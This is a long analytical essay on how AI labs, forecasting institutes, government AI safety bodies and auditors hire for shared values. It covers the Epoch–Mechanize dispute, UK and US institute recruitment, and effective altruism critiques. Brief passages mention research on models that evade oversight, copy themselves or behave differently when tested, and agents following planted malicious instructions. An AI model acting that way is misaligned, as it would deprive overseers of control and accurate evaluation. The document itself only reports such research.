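Forlini compares the interview to the culture-fit tests used by other large technology companies. Amazon trains some employees as "bar raisers", who interview candidates for teams other than their own and judge them against the company's leadership principles. OpenAI has copied the most useful part, the interviewer from outside the hiring team. A manager whose team has been short of a person for four months may talk herself into accepting a doubtful candidate, but an interviewer from another team doesn't face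 the same pressure to fill the post. That independence helps whether the company is assessing honesty, diligence or concern about AI.

The outsider also makes a common standard possible, which was one of OpenAI's aims. A company of 100 people can rely on its founders to know what to look for, but in a company of thousands, departments will start hiring for different qualities unless somebody compares their decisions.

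Amazon's principles mostly concern how people should work and lead, so colleagues can see within months whether a recruit lives up to them. The company can then retrain bar raisers who keep approving people who turn out badly. Commitment to a safety mission, by contrast, may show only on the rare occasion when it conflicts with the employer's interests. OpenAI's staff had one such occasion in November 2023, but it is hard to tell from the 747 signatures who was acting on principle.

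Marketing staff influence what the company tells the public about its risks, so beginning the mission interviews with them could serve safety even though they don't choose research projects or decide when a model is ready. Kokotajlo had complained about the communications department's power over research. Human resources may matter more, because its recruiters write the job advertisements, select CVs and explain the company to applicants. Their idea of a good candidate therefore affects every other team, including those that have no mission interview yet.

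## Epoch AI and the founding of Mechanize

OpenAI's new mission interview is supposed to leave room for disagreement. A forecasting institute needs disagreement even more, because its forecasts are useful only if readers trust that it would have reported the opposite result just as readily. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies how fast AI is advancing and why, employed people who feared the technology and people who didn't. In April 2025, three former Epoch researchers founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Many people who worried about AI concluded that money meant for safety had been spent training people who were now speeding AI up.

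### Who paid for Epoch, and what its director wanted

Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three, had co-founded Epoch in 2022, according to Fortune. Much of Epoch's money came from funders worried about AI risk. One participant in the later argument said Open Philanthropy had contributed $9 million. Epoch also used EA's online forum to ask for donations in early 2023 and to advertise jobs as late as December 2024. People who read these posts could easily have assumed that Epoch's staff shared forum users' fears about AI.

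Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, had given a different account before Mechanize launched. He said he had started Epoch to get evidence about AI and its risks, and that his colleagues ranged from very worried to sceptical. The more outspoken ones tended to be sceptical, though nobody dismissed the risk. Managers had decided not to publish on the danger itself, partly because they disagreed about it and thought the evidence too weak. They also expected that discussing it would put off sceptical readers.

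Sevilla thought Open Philanthropy mainly wanted evidence for its own forecasts. He had turned down topics its staff suggested, and he said Epoch had complete editorial control. After the launch, he said that a range of views helped Epoch "figure out what will actually happen". An employer who believes this has little reason to screen applicants by whether they fear AI.

### The launch and the quarrel

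In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work, not from "geniuses in a data center". They put the world's annual wages at about $60 trillion. They wrote that automating all of that work could bring vast abundance, and they wanted it as soon as possible.

Mechanize sells AI companies simulated workplaces for training their models. A model might have to add a feature to a program or find a bug in it. The simulation grades the result, and the AI company uses the grade as a reward, so the model learns to do more of what scored well. The company started with software engineering, but The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* quotes Besiroglu as saying the goal is "to fully automate work".

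Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics feared for Epoch's reputation, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025), and one of Epoch's directors sarcastically called the news a birthday present. Epoch nevertheless reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as an endorsement.

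One critic accused Matthew Barnett of taking money from people who wanted to slow AI down and using the results to speed it up. The critic later corrected this to say that the funders had wanted to understand AI's progress to make it safer. Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI, that Mechanize had separate investors, and that it didn't plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's benchmarks or data. He thought it absurd that past funding should oblige him to follow the funders' views forever.

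Another participant suggested a limited obligation instead, like the one that stops a lawyer from taking a client's money one month and acting for the opponent the next. Even so, he said he would probably clear Barnett of wrongdoing. A more sympathetic reader considered the arrangement a fair trade between people with partly different aims, in which the funders got research and the researchers got skills and a reputation.

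Barnett also defended the company's purpose, arguing that faster AI would bring people alive today better medicine and more wealth sooner, and that he foresaw no long-term damage large enough to outweigh those gains. Critics worried most about automating software engineering, because AI systems that write software might improve themselves faster and faster. Barnett thought this was unlikely, and saw programming simply as a large and growing part of the office work that employers pay for.

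### From start-up to Google

Some people thought the critics were taking Mechanize too seriously. One pointed out that very ambitious start-ups usually fail, and expected this one to have a negligible effect.

Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a $500 million valuation, and in May it released a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026; roughly, "Google said to be poaching a year-old AI coding team for over ten billion yuan"). In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology, while Mechanize stayed independent.

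The deal was complete by 12 September. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten engineers had reportedly followed him, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) (roughly, "Google completes talent acquisition of Mechanize to fix its weakness in AI coding"). Guive Assadi took over as Mechanize's chief executive. The final price is unclear.

Google evidently expected the team to improve its models, so the worry about acceleration was plausible. Mechanize's effect on the pace of AI development is much harder to estimate, because Google could have hired other engineers or bought similar training material elsewhere.

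### Sharing values and sharing beliefs about the facts

Anyone drawing a lesson for hiring had to decide what had gone wrong. The founders may never have shared the mission of reducing AI risk. They may have shared their critics' values but disagreed with them about the facts. Or they may have been worried about AI risk when they arrived at Epoch and later changed their minds.

Values and factual beliefs are easy to confuse because either can lead to the same opinion about AI. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year sooner would save 20 million lives through better medicine, but would slightly raise the chance that AI kills everybody. Suppose also that another trillion people would live in the future, in addition to the about 8 billion alive now. The table shows the expected deaths from the added risk and whether they outweigh the 20 million lives saved.

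| Whose lives count | Added risk of 0.001% | Added risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 80,000 deaths: speed up | 8 million deaths: speed up |
| People alive now and in the future | 10 million deaths: speed up | 1 billion deaths: slow down |

Only someone who both counts future people and believes the higher estimate of the risk wants to slow AI down. If an employer asks candidates whether AI should slow down, three people who disagree about ethics, risk or both will all say no. One of them, a longtermist who thinks the risk is tiny, would share all the employer's values and still join Mechanize.

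Barnett's account fits a disagreement about facts better than the alternatives. He says he still considers himself an effective altruist "in the senses that matter", because he uses evidence to improve the world, ranks problems by their scale, and cares about foreigners and animals. His defence of Mechanize depends largely on the factual claim that faster AI won't predictably cause great long-term harm. But he also gives a lot of weight to benefits for people alive today, so his values may differ somewhat from those of the longtermists who funded Epoch.

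The evidence that Barnett changed his mind while at Epoch is weak. One defender pointed out in 2025 that Barnett had been arguing publicly and at length against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, since about the time Epoch was founded. If he ever shared the critics' fears, he had probably lost them by then.

Less is known about Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. A listener who heard three podcasts from around the time of the launch was very confident that none of the founders accepted the usual arguments about AI risk. This suggests that they did not share the mission in 2025, but it doesn't show when their doubts began. They may also have been fully committed to Epoch's own mission of producing reliable evidence about AI, while the critics were judging them by the mission of Epoch's funders.

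Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, had the clearest change of mind. He said he had become more sceptical of the risk over about two years, after watching how society reacted to AI, taking part in several risk evaluations, and seeing the technology develop more gradually than he had expected. He now favoured slightly faster development, though he was nervous about this and described his beliefs as brittle.

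Sevilla's values also differed from those of many critics. He wanted his older relatives to live long enough to benefit from AI. He said he would not accept a century's delay even if it cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He did not think this was the real choice, however. Some critics objected that effective altruists are supposed to be impartial. Others replied that hardly any effective altruists care about strangers as much as they care about their own parents.

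Money is another possible explanation. Chris Leong, one of the most persistent critics, suspected that the prospect of making money from the AI boom had distorted the founders' judgement, though he admitted he had no way of knowing. If the three founders still held half the company in April 2026, their shares were worth $250 million on paper. But Barnett can't have invented his argument to justify the company, because he had been making much the same argument for years before it existed.

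Money may have influenced which beliefs people acted on. A researcher who thinks AI is safe can start a company during a boom, while a worried colleague with the same skills has no equally profitable way to act on that worry. One participant in the debate added that the optimist's income then depends on not changing his mind. The founders' careers therefore suggest that an institute with mixed views will lose its optimists to industry more often than its pessimists, even if everybody is honest. They don't show that people without shared values abandon their beliefs for money sooner, since none of the founders seems to have given up a belief.

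### What an interview could have found

If the founders never shared the mission, a direct question would probably have revealed that. Barnett was open about his views, and an employer would have learned more from an hour of reading his published work than from an interview. Besiroglu never had to pass an interview because he helped found Epoch AI. Only the funders could have asked him about his plans, and they would have had to look beyond the research proposal.

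If the disagreement was about facts, a typical values interview would have missed it. Barnett could sincerely have said that he wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity. Anthropic's questions about moral quandaries and worthless shares would not have revealed much either, since someone can be honest, generous and mistaken about AI risk. An interviewer would have had to ask how likely the candidate thought a catastrophe was, how much the risk would rise if development sped up, and what work the candidate would refuse to do.

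An interview can't detect a change of mind that hasn't happened yet. Suppose an institute hires only people who are worried about AI risk, and each year one in ten of those still worried becomes a sceptic. After three years, 27% of its original staff are sceptics, even though they all answered honestly when they were hired. The institute could ask candidates what evidence would change their minds, but the best answer a forecaster can give describes evidence that could plausibly appear, and some of it may. Sevilla said he became less worried because of things he had observed. Whether or not he interpreted them correctly, an institute that treated this as a hiring failure would be asking its researchers not to learn from their work.

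### Whether to screen harder

Leong concluded that organizations should hire more carefully for forecasting and evaluating AI systems. But he also thought forecasting groups needed a range of views to counter bias, and he blamed the founders for making that harder, in what he called a "massive burning of the commons". If sceptics might leave to build what the funders fear, colleagues will share less with them and funders will hesitate to pay for their work.

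Yarrow Bouchard, who doubts that AGI is near, replied that an institute which hires only people who believe it is near will produce forecasts that repeat the belief it hired for. Suppose half the qualified researchers fear a catastrophe and expect AGI in ten years on average, while the other half don't fear one and expect AGI in thirty. A mixed team's average forecast would be twenty years. A team hired only from those who fear a catastrophe would forecast ten, even if nobody made an error and no applicant was asked about timelines. A reader couldn't tell how much of the difference came from evidence and how much from hiring.

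David Mathers, another participant, suggested a compromise. Some people expect AGI to arrive late but think it will be dangerous whenever it comes. Others, like him, put the danger at about one in a thousand, which they still consider far too high to ignore. An institute could hire from all these groups and turn away only people who want to speed AI up. This would preserve much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, which suits an institute that seldom publishes on risk. It would work much less well for an institute that estimates the risk itself, because the people it turned away would mostly be those with the lowest estimates. It would also have excluded Sevilla, who supports faster development and has kept running Epoch.

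People on both sides use Epoch's work. Sevilla pointed out that two widely read forecasts of very fast progress, AI 2027 and Situational Awareness, rely heavily on its research, although he disagrees with both. Governments and companies that don't share EA's fears may also be more willing to trust figures from an institute that doesn't require its staff to share them. Three people leaving for one start-up can't show how often such departures happen, and stricter screening would put this use and trust at risk every year to prevent an occasional one. That looks like a bad trade-off for a forecasting body. It would make more sense for a group whose confidential work would directly help someone build more powerful systems.

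An employer worried about departures can instead set conditions on what people do after they leave. Epoch could ask recruits, whatever their views, to agree in writing not to use unpublished data or private conversations in a commercial venture, and perhaps to wait some months before starting one, where the law allows it. The agreement would need careful wording, because when Barnett said Mechanize would make no "meaningful" use of Epoch's work, Leong replied that the word could cover a great deal. No agreement could make researchers forget what they had learned about where AI models fail, which is probably the most useful thing Mechanize's founders took with them.

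Funders have a different problem because an organization can change between receiving a grant and spending it. In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, and its director's views shifted considerably during that period. Long grants give researchers time to work on hard problems, but they also give donors fewer chances to respond to such a shift. A funder could ask an institute's leaders to report each year what they believe about AI risk, and promise that an honest change of mind won't by itself end the grant. Without that promise, the leaders would have a strong reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

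## Government institutes and independent auditors

An institute like Epoch can decide whether to ask recruits what they believe about AI risk, but a government department has much less freedom. In Britain, a section of a 2010 statute, *Selections for appointments to the civil service*, requires departments to choose outside recruits on merit, through fair and open competition. According to the Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment*, this rule should get the best person into each job and prevent bias. An employer that rejects someone for a philosophical belief, or for lacking one, may also breach the Equality Act.

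The UK AI Security Institute hires under these rules. It tests AI models, often before release, and advises ministers on the risks. The government launched it in 2023, and by mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. Its managers, who describe it as a start-up inside government, needed several exceptions to the usual rules to build it.

### Exceptions and allowances

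The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how these exceptions came about. In 2024 the institute told the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that the researchers it wanted usually went from application to first day in about a week. The law allows exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission therefore tried "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to certain kinds of post without asking permission each time. In return, the institute had to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it had hired. The Commission later raised the limit and offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

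The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute appointed at senior pay between April and October 2025. Each was appointed for 24 months, in jobs ranging from head of alignment to chief information security officer. The other 18 people on the list, from four other programmes, were all on secondment. Exceptions are fairly common across the civil service. The Commission considered 442 in the first 11 months of 2025, according to its *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025).

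A post filled by exception can still be advertised publicly. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised one with the contract type "Temporary (not fair and open)". But a manager who wants to hire within a week has little time to find and assess strangers, and will be tempted to choose people whose work is already familiar to colleagues.

Pay also needed a special arrangement. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* lists a top package of £145,000, made up of a £71,525 base salary and a "technical allowance". The allowance lets the institute double a specialist's pay without changing the civil service grades. But the bands for mid-level and senior staff were the same as in 2024, and £145,000 is far below what Anthropic pays senior engineers.

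As in the Zambian experiment, able people who apply despite the prospect of better pay elsewhere may also be committed. However, an ambitious engineer might accept two years of lower pay to work with unreleased models, then take that experience to a company.

### Testing priorities without testing belief

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also considers motivation. On its careers page, it says "mission-first owners" thrive there. In *People Adviser*, an advertisement for a human resources job paying £33,015, it sought someone "strongly aligned with AISI's mission" and requested no other kind of alignment.

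For research posts, the institute asks for "good research taste", which it defines as the ability to identify what is important, choose productive directions and avoid dead ends. It counts experience with MATS or a similar programme as a useful sign but not a requirement. Built In carries an advertisement for an alignment red-teaming job, apparently also at the institute. The advertisement, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, goes further and lists as highly desirable a record of prioritizing projects by "potential impact, feasibility, and the relative novelty of the research area".

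Those criteria are close to the three factors in effective altruism's framework. The employer treats prioritization as a skill, which an interviewer can check by asking why a candidate chose one project over another and what happened. A researcher who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely could still answer well. If supporters of value-aligned hiring mainly fear that recruits will drift to easy problems, such questions address that fear more directly than asking which books a candidate has read.

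The state also screens candidates in some ways that private groups don't. Some posts require security vetting, and the highest level usually requires at least ten years of recent residence in Britain. Peter Wallich, who used to advise the institute on AI risk, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that slow clearance can prevent foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. He also thinks that name-blind recruitment and standard panels make it harder to recognize specialists. He is probably right that a panel loses information when it can't see who wrote an important paper. But hiding names also protects capable people the panel hasn't heard of, and outsiders to the AI safety field say they need that protection.

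### Who arrives

In mid-2026 the institute's leaders came from both government and AI research. The interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and an earlier director had worked in the prime minister's private office. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leung became vice-chair that autumn (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and the careers page now describes Irving as a former chief scientist. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

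The 15 senior recruits of 2025 had similarly mixed backgrounds. Benjamin Hilton, the head of alignment, had written about AI risk for 80,000 Hours. Shahar Avin had worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Aidan Peppin, by contrast, had worked at the AI company Cohere and at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned mostly with AI's effects on people today. Nobody seems to have published a count of the staff who came through effective altruism.

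Some of the institute's hires would have been value-aligned even if interviewers had ignored candidates' beliefs. In spring 2026 the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed several of the institute's vacancies and described one as a way to have direct impact on an important cause. People who read the board are already looking for that kind of work.

Self-selection can strongly affect who gets hired, even when a panel chooses purely on skill. Suppose 10,000 engineers could do a job and 500 of them belong to the AI safety community. If 20% of those 500 apply and 1% of everyone else does, the institute gets 100 applications from the community and 95 from outside it. The panel would then take about half its recruits from 5% of the qualified engineers. To change this, the institute would have to advertise more widely, because fairer interviews would not affect who applies.

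### The dispute at NIST

The American government put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for neutral work on measurement. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. At least two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter told VentureBeat that staff feared his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process.

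The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, announced in April that Christiano would be head of AI safety and would design tests of the most advanced models. This confirmed the sources' account of the appointment, but not the threats or the allegation about the process. It is still unclear how many people objected, and no mass resignation became public.

Christiano would have passed almost any professional screen. He had helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback that made chatbots practical, led alignment research at OpenAI, and founded the group from which METR later split off. So the reported objection was to his outlook and associates, and rejecting him on those grounds would also have been a test of belief. The complaint about process is more serious, if true, because when officials skip the usual steps, colleagues can't tell whether they chose someone for his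 ability or because he agreed with them.

The institute has since changed for reasons that had little to do with him. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. That June, within 18 months of some staff worrying that longtermists would take over the institute's agenda, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and on protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

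### The cost of being associated with effective altruism

By 2026 the objection to effective altruists had spread from anonymous staff to members of the cabinet. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" that September. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and an under-secretary called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini explains that the administration opposes AI regulation partly because it fears losing ground to China and upsetting the stock market. Attacking a movement with an unpopular-sounding name was a way to discredit a much wider concern.

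In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a former American diplomat, replied that the critics were judging effective altruism by its loudest members. She pointed to the movement's work on malaria, lead poisoning and housing, and said that people who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 50% are a minority even within AI safety. She also argued that AI safety is becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes, and that many people now join it because they care about AI, without any particular interest in effective altruism.

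If Olvera is right, public bodies can increasingly recruit people who know the field but have no tie to the movement. This would only partly protect them, because a hostile politician could still attack a body over one employee who has such a tie. The attack is also easier when the movement leans one way politically. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of the movement's members placed themselves on the left, and a regulator or testing institute must be credible to governments of both parties.

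The attacks may not have worked on the public. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since they began, and a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But a government institute depends on ministers for its budget, and they can close it regardless of public opinion. Britain's institute has had some protection since February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that he was renaming it to reflect its focus on security. He mentioned weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which few voters of any party think the government should neglect.

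A documented hiring process is probably the best defence against accusations of ideological recruitment, and exceptions to open competition weaken that defence. An institute that ran a competition can show critics the criteria and the scores, while one that used a class approval has to explain why it didn't hold one. The Commission partly makes up for this by publishing the names of senior recruits, so anyone can check where they used to work.

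### Too few auditors

Governments could also leave much of the checking to private auditors. American policymakers increasingly favour independent verification organizations, which would inspect AI companies roughly as accounting firms inspect company accounts. Illinois passed the first such requirement in July 2026. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that a stricter Massachusetts bill would require yearly audits of whether companies follow their own safety practices, plus an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months.

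Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose courses cover some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that "very few people" can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, thought the shortage could be overcome but would take a concerted effort. METR already does similar work, but only when companies invite it.

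If the Massachusetts rules covered ten companies, they might require about 40 full-time auditors, fewer than half the technical staff of Britain's institute. This rough estimate assumes three risk assessments a year at each company, each taking eight people six weeks. That comes to 1,440 weeks of work, or about 32 full-time people. Yearly audits would add another nine if each took five people eight weeks. But if half of the qualified people had recently worked for the company in question, owned its shares or were married to someone there, the field would need about 80 people to find 40 who could do the work, and more if each company had several models to assess.

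Most of the American advocates assume a government agency would be too slow to do this itself and would struggle to pay for it. The British institute is a partial counterexample. It recruited more than 100 technical specialists within three years, but had to get around normal hiring rules to do so. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin that their planned bill would have the government do some of the auditing while private organizations build up their staff.

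### What auditors use in place of shared values

Financial auditing relies on rules that deter bad or dishonest work, rather than on checking whether auditors care about investors. American auditors need a licence, which requires an exam and supervised experience. They may not own shares in a company they audit. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief within a year of working on the audit, the firm can no longer audit that client. The partner in charge must hand the audit over to someone else after five years. Investors can sue over a negligent audit, and a separate board inspects the firms and can fine them.

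There is good evidence that such rules can change how people behave without changing who is hired. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. The auditors came from the same profession as before and were not selected for their environmental values. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

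The experiment worked partly because a second engineer could measure the same chimney. AI auditors seldom have anything so definite to check. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so an exam could be out of date before many people had passed it. Bramwell (2026) complained in *Column* that the Illinois law requires an audit by members of "a profession that does not exist". Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want governments to require audits by professionals who follow established standards. Somebody has to write those standards first, which is why *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for permanent bodies to do so.

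Conflict-of-interest rules could take effect sooner because they don't depend on settled science. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, has already published some, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks they have many gaps. He imagines a man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. Halfway through an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, the forum's employment rules don't cover past consulting, recent jobs or pending offers, and its donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

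Bak-Coleman's earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how people move among the forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. For example, the head of one member organization had advised OpenAI and then run the AI programme at a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman treats the shared funding as a threat to independence, though it could bias evaluations in either direction. A donor who fears AI has a reason to want severe evaluations, while one whose fortune is in Anthropic shares may prefer lenient ones.

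Audit rules exist so that outsiders don't have to take an evaluator's word that she cares too much about safety to be swayed by a job offer. She may be right, but they can't verify it. The rules also protect her, because a company that dislikes her findings can't blame them on her shares or family ties. But the rules address only conflicts of interest. An auditor without any could still overlook a danger because everyone she trained with considers it far-fetched, or exaggerate one because all her friends fear it. Mixed teams would be a better remedy for that.

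Rotation and liability are harder to copy in AI auditing. Nuclear inspectors who work full-time at American power stations traditionally move to another site within seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the operators. An AI auditor who changed companies that often would still meet the same few hundred people at conferences. The threat of a lawsuit works best when the auditor could pay for the harm. An evaluation group with $20 million can lose no more for missing a $100 billion disaster than for missing a $20 million one, so liability gives it little extra reason to look for the worst outcomes. Insurance could raise the amount at stake if an insurer were willing to price the risk.

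Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who should audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so she would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the inspections in financial auditing and the repeat measurements in Gujarat suggest that her question is reasonable.

### Whether the problems became easier

The British institute hires without a test of belief, but its research does not appear to have drifted toward easy or fashionable problems. A longtermist who ranked problems by importance could have chosen much the same ones. The institute studies cyberattacks, the safeguards on AI models, alignment, and the control of systems that might not behave as intended. It also studies whether models could copy themselves or evade human oversight, and one team investigates models that recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

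The AI Security Institute estimated that recent AI models with freely downloadable weights were four to seven months behind leading closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Another of its projects, published in *Science*, tested how well 19 AI models could change people's political opinions, with nearly 77,000 participants. In that study, extra training and better prompts increased persuasion more than tailoring messages to the individual did, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

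John Wentworth might see the estimate of the hacking gap as another search under the streetlight, since the gap is much easier to measure than whether a superhuman system would obey. The institute also tells applicants that it wants pragmatists who "drop work that doesn't" affect decisions, which could discourage research that would have no use for ten years. But a minister deciding whether to restrict open models needs to know how long Britain has to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears. The estimate is useful for that decision, and no company selling open or closed models would be a neutral source for it.

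The agenda is therefore some evidence against the claim that recruits must be screened for their beliefs if they are to choose important problems. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people from the safety community helped write the agenda. The institute also selects on skill from a pool that already contains many committed applicants, and a department that advertised only on the ordinary civil service website might have ended up studying something else.

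Politicians influenced the choice of problems more visibly at the American institute. In 2025, after changing its name, the institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This is a real security weakness, but the decision to look for it in a Chinese model suited the administration's interest in competing with China. Even if the institute had hired only devoted longtermists, they would have had to work on the same assignment or resign.

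The law may make hiring auditors easier by limiting what they have to judge. Illinois requires auditors to compare a company's conduct with its own promises, so a company that promised little could pass. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Irwin describes, would have them judge whether the largest companies' precautions are good enough. That judgment requires an opinion about which dangers matter and how much risk is acceptable, which an accountant's training doesn't supply. An audit firm could hire most of its staff for skill, as accounting firms do, and consider more carefully the views of the few people who write its standards, including whether they disagree with one another.

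## The critique of value alignment inside effective altruism, 2020 to 2026

Years before politicians attacked effective altruism, some of its members were asking whether the movement had enough internal disagreement. They feared that if employers kept hiring people with the same values, people in the field would be unable to see their own mistakes. Carla Zoe Cremer, who had been involved in the movement since 2015, set out this argument on its online forum in 2020.

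### Cremer's argument

Cremer accepted that people who agree work together efficiently. They spend less time debating methods and goals, and they tend to like one another. Hiring such people looks like an easy saving to a movement that wants to do the most good with every dollar.

However, she thought effective altruists did not yet know what doing the most good would involve. They were trying to answer some of the hardest questions in ethics and about the distant future, so they were bound to make mistakes and needed people who would notice them. A uniform group notices fewer mistakes because its members may share an assumption without realizing there is an alternative, or know the alternatives but never examine them. The group seriously investigates another view only when a member finds it plausible enough to ask for an investigation.

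Suppose five people check a plan that contains a serious error, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will notice it. If they think so alike that they all notice it or all miss it, the chance stays at 30%, and the last four checks add nothing. Real colleagues fall somewhere in between. In Van den Steen's model of corporate culture, people who agree also collect less information.

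Cremer argued that status made the problem worse. She wrote that the community prized intelligence and regarded a few leaders as intimidatingly clever. A member puzzled by a leader's decision might not know whether they disagreed with it or had failed to understand it, and they risked looking slow if they spoke up. In her account, members also thought it humble to defer to people who had spent longer on a question. Because they trusted one another more than the average academic expert, they could dismiss outside criticism without looking into it.

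Hiring then reinforces the pattern. Leaders choose staff and grant recipients who think as they do, and some of those people become the next leaders. Others see that they don't fit in and leave, or never apply. None of this requires bad intentions. The group still welcomes small disagreements, which may even reassure everyone that it can correct itself, but criticizing its basic assumptions becomes risky.

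Cremer based much of this on her own experience and said she didn't know how strong the effect was. She asked for research on how much alignment is useful, since a group that agrees on too little can also fail. She also couldn't find a clear public definition of "value-aligned", although the movement's central organizations often used the term.

### How readers answered her

Many readers agreed with at least part of the essay. One accepted that members relied too heavily on amateur research by their peers and deferred to leaders without checking whether those leaders deserved it. But this reader saw longtermists as an interest group speaking for future people, and thought the group didn't need to be as diverse as humanity because it wouldn't decide humanity's future alone. Another thought a young movement should start uniform and broaden later, because a vague one can't attract talent or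 agree on anything. This argument would justify a strict values screen only temporarily, and someone would have to decide when to end it.

Cremer had also complained that effective altruists rarely published in academic journals. A reader replied by citing David Roodman, who reviewed research on prison and crime for Open Philanthropy. He found fatal flaws in about half of the leading studies and concluded that somewhat less imprisonment would probably not increase crime. Many journals rejected his paper, apparently because it offered no new method. Academics clearly have blind spots too, but Roodman's review was valuable because an outsider rechecked work that specialists had accepted, which is what Cremer wanted people to do for effective altruism.

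Some readers thought the meaning of "value-aligned" had narrowed. One recalled that it once meant sincerely wanting to work out how to do good, but said some people now also expected agreement that human extinction was the most important problem. Another worried that the term gave managers an excuse to hire people who reminded them of themselves.

### A package of beliefs

In early 2023, after the collapse of FTX, about ten anonymous effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a long criticism of how the movement thinks and governs itself. In an extract, *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, they offered the definition that Cremer had been unable to find. They claimed that people who call someone "value-aligned" rarely mean only that the person wants to do the most good. They usually mean that the person accepts a package of views common in the movement's main institutions:

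- the aim of doing the most good possible;
- longtermism;
- utilitarianism, usually the "total" kind, which tries to maximize the sum of well-being;
- habits of reasoning from the rationalist community, especially putting probabilities on beliefs and revising them as evidence arrives;
- a liberal, technocratic style of philanthropy, in which experts direct the money;
- a view of history as a story of progress;
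- the ranking of problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness;
- a "techno-utopian" approach to existential risk, which judges a catastrophe largely by the vast, technologically advanced future that it would prevent.

The anonymous critics pointed out that a person can want to do the most good and reject the other seven views in the package. Screening for the whole package is therefore much stricter than screening for that motive alone. If a well-meaning candidate had a 70% chance of accepting each of the seven views, and the views were unrelated, only about 8% of such candidates would accept them all. In practice the views tend to go together, so the share would be higher, but an employer could still turn away many people who care deeply about the mission.

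Several of the proposed reforms concern hiring. The critics wanted employers to say which values they mean by "value alignment", and to judge a candidate's expertise separately from intelligence, seniority and orthodoxy. For mid-level and senior research posts, they preferred an expert in the subject to a prominent or highly aligned effective altruist. They also wanted employers to seek out people with heretical views, since someone who believes an unpopular argument will present it better than a colleague playing devil's advocate.

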